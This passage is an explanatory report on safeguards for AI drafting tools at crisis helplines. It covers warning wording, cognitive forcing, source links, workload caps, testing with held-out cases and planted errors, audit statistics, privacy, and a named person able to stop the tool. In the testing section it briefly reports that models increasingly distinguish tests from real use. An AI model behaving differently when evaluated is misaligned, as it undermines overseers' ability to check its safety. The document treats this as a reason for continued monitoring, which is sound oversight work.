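The wording of a risk warning also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

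Some participants also received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction to call the police or a flag for risk of violence. When clinicians received biased instructions, their odds of choosing to call the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for men described as Muslim than for others. When they received biased flags, neither difference was clear. People without clinical training showed the same pattern.

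However, flags also had less influence than instructions when the model was unbiased. An instruction from that model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7, while a flag multiplied them by 1.6. Among the non-clinicians, the flag had no clear effect. If a service words its warnings gently, volunteers may therefore ignore some correct ones.

How firmly the tool should word its advice probably depends on the harm done if it is wrong. Sending police to a client who isn't violent can endanger that client, so the tool should describe the risk and leave the decision to the counsellor. Asking about suicide unnecessarily does much less harm, so a firm prompt to ask is easier to defend.

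Regular practice without AI drafts is meant to preserve the knowledge needed to review them. Cooper and colleagues observe that an omission is "invisible to a psychologist who cannot name what is missing". The Stanford trial supports such practice, at least for empathy, when trainees also get feedback, but it didn't measure whether they got better at reviewing drafts.

The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that alternating between aided and unaided shifts may not be enough. A more careful approach would let trainees use AI drafts only after they pass an unaided test that includes indirect hints of suicide, and would repeat the test every few months. This takes time from trainees and supervisors, and a service short of volunteers may have to delay the tool's benefits for the people who find writing hardest.

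### Safeguards borrowed from medicine and teaching

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem before they can rely on an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. In a crisis chat, the tool could withhold its draft until the volunteer has marked the most worrying line in the client's message and decided whether to ask about suicide.

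In an early experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants viewed photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. They received advice from a simulated AI that identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the advice immediately. Others had to answer first, click to request the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Found the right ingredient to replace | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
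|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Advice with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost on questions where the AI gave wrong advice. Even with this safeguard, they would have done much better on those questions without the AI.

A newer experiment is closer to counselling because its participants had to interpret people's behaviour. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers 12 classroom scenarios. In one, a pupil rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice attributed the pupil's silence to a lack of engagement and recommended calling on pupils at random.

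In one study, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, either before seeing the AI's advice or only afterwards. When the advice was misleading, those who chose first copied it completely in 25.8% of cases, compared with 46.8% for the others. Those who chose first also got both the plan and the reason right more often (53.5% against 37.3%). When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%), but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful loss from choosing first.

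Yan's participants chose from lists that included the right answer, whereas the volunteer reading about the dog has to think of the missing question. Having to form a view won't help if that view is also wrong. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. A volunteer who has already decided that the woman needs sleep may therefore find the faulty draft especially convincing.

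The order also made little difference in one trial of diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate* reports that clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave a second opinion, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups scored higher than clinicians without AI, who averaged 75%. These are overall scores, so they don't show which order better protects people from wrong advice.

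Forcing has other drawbacks. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), it can make people rely less on correct advice. *An Experimental Comparison* reports that people often find the most effective forms frustrating or cumbersome. A therapist writing weekly feedback can reasonably spend several minutes on their own assessment first. In a crisis chat, two clicks seem acceptable, but a compulsory 30-second wait could leave a client who is in danger without an answer.

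Links from an AI summary to its sources are better suited to catching invented facts. If a session note attributed a mother's suicidal threats to the client, the therapist could click the sentence, read the client's actual words and see the mistake at once.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a similar feature with 46 dermatology physicians. Their tool answered medical questions and linked its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% after seeing the tool's answer and sources.

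The links also made some wrong answers more persuasive. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the AI, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of this large gap.

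A client's sentence is usually quicker to check than a textbook passage, but it can mislead when the tool takes it out of context, for example by presenting "I'm fine, honestly" as proof that a client has no suicidal thoughts. Counsellors also can't use links to find omissions, because a summary that leaves out the dog has no sentence about it to click on. A developer could highlight everything the client said that the summary doesn't use, but in a long chat the counsellor might then have to reread most of the conversation, which would use up the time the summary was supposed to save.

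### Limits on drafts and workload

A service can turn off AI drafts when a client may be in danger and alert a supervisor instead. Roca and colleagues recommend clear procedures for passing on high-risk cases, and want clinicians to confirm or edit any AI text with clinical consequences. They present these as design principles and don't report testing them.

The case for switching drafts off in these chats is that an error would do the most harm there and the client needs someone's full attention. However, some of the Indian counsellors found the tool most useful in these chats, partly because it reminded them of safety checks. A compromise would be to remove the draft reply but keep a short checklist written by clinicians.

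A switch also works only if someone notices the danger. If neither the volunteer nor the software recognises the line about the dog as a warning sign, the tool will go on drafting. Many peer platforms have no supervisor to call, and where supervisors exist, they need enough time to respond. If 17% of Sahar's roughly 50,000 yearly chats involved suicide risk, as in the sample its volunteers rated, supervisors would receive about 8,500 alerts a year, or 23 a day, not counting false alarms from software.

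Capping the number of simultaneous chats gives counsellors more time to read both the client's messages and the drafts, but it also means the service needs more counsellors. Suppose 60 people are writing to a service at its busiest hour. With three chats each, 20 counsellors can answer them all, but a cap of two would require 30. If the service can't find the other ten, 20 people have to wait, and some may leave before anyone answers.

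A flexible cap might reduce that drawback. Counsellors could handle three ordinary chats but take no new ones while a client is at high risk, and pass an existing chat to a colleague if necessary. Information can be lost in a handover, so the colleague should read the recent messages and not just an AI summary. If AI drafts make replies faster, a service shouldn't raise its cap in response, because counsellors need that time for checking.

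### Testing the tool and the people who use it

Cooper and colleagues advise evaluating a tool before it becomes part of daily practice, because a tool is "far easier to decline than to remove". To test a tool for a crisis service, clinicians could write several hundred realistic conversations, including indirect hints of suicide, sudden bereavements and messages in broken English. The developer would run each conversation several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same message.

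The service should keep some of these conversations secret so that the developer can't adjust the tool to pass them. They should also look like real chats. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The service therefore still needs to check real messages after launch, even if the tool did well in testing.

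A service needs to retest its system after every change of model or system prompt. The Swedish trial switched to a newer OpenAI model after its first weeks, and services that rent a model from an outside company may face such changes often. A stronger model can still introduce a new fault, for instance if it follows an instruction to sound warm more closely than the old model did. Retesting takes clinicians' time and delays improvements, so a service might test small changes on a short set of critical cases and new models on the full set.

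None of this tests whether counsellors catch errors in AI drafts, so a service also has to show them drafts with known errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a hospital care article, recommends training clinicians in simulations that include deliberately wrong AI advice. In counselling, too, planted errors belong in simulated chats, because a faulty draft in a live chat could reach a client if the block on sending it failed.

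A test with only a few planted errors gives a poor estimate of one counsellor's catch rate. If a counsellor catches eight out of ten, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Testing 20 counsellors with ten errors each would give a much better estimate for the service as a whole. Using the test to assess the service is also fairer than using it to judge individuals, because a low average points to problems with the tool, training or workload. Counsellors may also look harder when they expect planted errors, so the result is probably closer to their best performance than to how they perform on an ordinary night shift.

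### What an audit can rule out

Logs should record the draft, the sent message, and the model and prompt version, so that a supervisor can trace a sudden rise in errors to an update. Reading every message would take too long, so most services will have to rely on samples.

Suppose a supervisor reads 300 randomly chosen messages and finds none that are harmful. If a share *p* of all messages were harmful, then:

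chance of finding none = (1 − *p*)^300

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, which is the upper 95% bound on the share of harmful messages. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of messages read.) The Indian study began with 94,209 messages from counsellors who used the drafting tool. For a collection of that size:

94,209 × 1% ≈ 940

A perfect audit result would therefore still be compatible with about 940 harmful messages. The true number could be zero, but the sample is too small to show that. Ruling out smaller numbers takes far more reading:

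| Harmful messages among 94,209 | Messages to read for a 95% chance of including at least one | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 940 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 100 | 2,800 | 93 hours |
| 10 | 24,400 | 813 hours |

These figures assume the supervisor recognises every harmful message they read. If they recognise only half, the bound after 300 messages doubles to 2%, or nearly 1,900 messages. Supervisors should therefore see the surrounding conversation, because a kind reply about a dog looks harmless on its own.

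A random sample also contains few of the messages that matter most. Suicidal thoughts or intentions appeared in about 16% of the Indian helpline's chats. If messages followed the same pattern, only 48 of the 300 would come from those chats, and finding no harm in them would leave an upper bound of about 6% on the rate of harmful messages there. A service should read extra messages from high-risk chats but keep sampling chats without a flag, because any missed warnings would be in those.

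### Incidents, client data and the power to stop

Audits can be combined with incident reports from counsellors, clients and supervisors. The reports should include near misses, such as a dangerous draft that a volunteer deleted, because the next volunteer might send a similar one. Someone then has to look for a pattern, tell the developer and warn other counsellors the same day.

Staff will report less if they expect to be blamed, so the service should treat an honest report of an ordinary mistake as a reason to examine the tool and the shift as well as the person. It also shouldn't judge the tool by the number of reports alone, because a rise may mean either that there are more errors or that staff are more willing to report them.

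Logs and reports contain some of the most private things a client writes. Cooper and colleagues call removing identifying details the minimum standard, but warn that the details needed to analyse a case often identify the person. In the United States, health privacy law can also require a signed agreement with the AI company, and many providers of general-purpose platforms say they don't comply with that law.

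Roca and colleagues report that Psypilot encrypts data, keeps it with providers in the EU and doesn't train its models on patients' information. Protecting privacy can conflict with other safeguards. Sending the model only a client's last few messages exposes less, but may omit an important detail from earlier in the conversation. Deleting logs after a week protects clients' privacy, but can destroy evidence of an error discovered later. A service could keep full logs for a fixed period, restrict who can read them and record each time someone does.

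Finally, one named person should be able to switch the tool off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a test that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first proposed for autonomous weapons, which is that responsibility should trace back to a human who understood the system and could influence it. A manager who neither understands the tool nor can influence it fails this test, regardless of job title.

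At a helpline, the person responsible for stopping the tool could be a clinical lead who receives the audit results and incident reports. They need authority to stop it without first asking the developer or the finance director, and a deputy for nights and weekends. The service should agree in advance what would trigger a stop, such as a draft that encourages self-harm or a new model that fails a critical test.

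Stopping the tool also has a drawback, because clients may wait longer for replies. The clinical lead may hesitate to stop it if counsellors can no longer manage without its drafts, or if the service has raised its caseload because of them. The service should therefore practise running a shift without the tool before it has to.

### Which safeguard fits which error

| Type of error | Main safeguard | Who can apply it | Where the support comes from |
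|---|---|---|---|
| The draft misses an indirect hint of suicide | The counsellor marks the main concern before seeing the draft | Developer builds it, service requires it | Experiments with trainee teachers and meal choices |
| The draft gives badly timed advice in the counsellor's name | Phrase suggestions after the counsellor has written a reply | Developer | A peer-support trial, for empathy only |
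| A summary or note invents or distorts a fact | Links to the client's own words | Developer builds them, counsellor checks them | A study of physicians, with mixed results |
| A summary leaves out a warning sign | Highlighting of client statements the summary doesn't use | Developer | Practical argument |
| A risk warning pushes the counsellor towards a harmful response | A description of the risk instead of an instruction | Developer and service | An experiment with crisis-hotline cases |
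| No warning appears for a client in danger | Audits that include chats without a flag | Service | Statistical argument |
| The counsellor approves drafts without reading them properly | A cap on chats, and planted errors in simulations | Service | Practical argument, and a recommendation from medicine |
| The counsellor no longer notices what a draft lacks | Regular unaided practice with feedback | Service and training bodies | A counselling trial, for short-term empathy only |
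| A new model or prompt introduces a fault | Repeat tests, and a named person who can stop the tool | Developer and service | Practical argument |
| Private messages reach people who shouldn't see them | Less data sent, restricted logs and a binding contract | Developer and service | Professional guidance |
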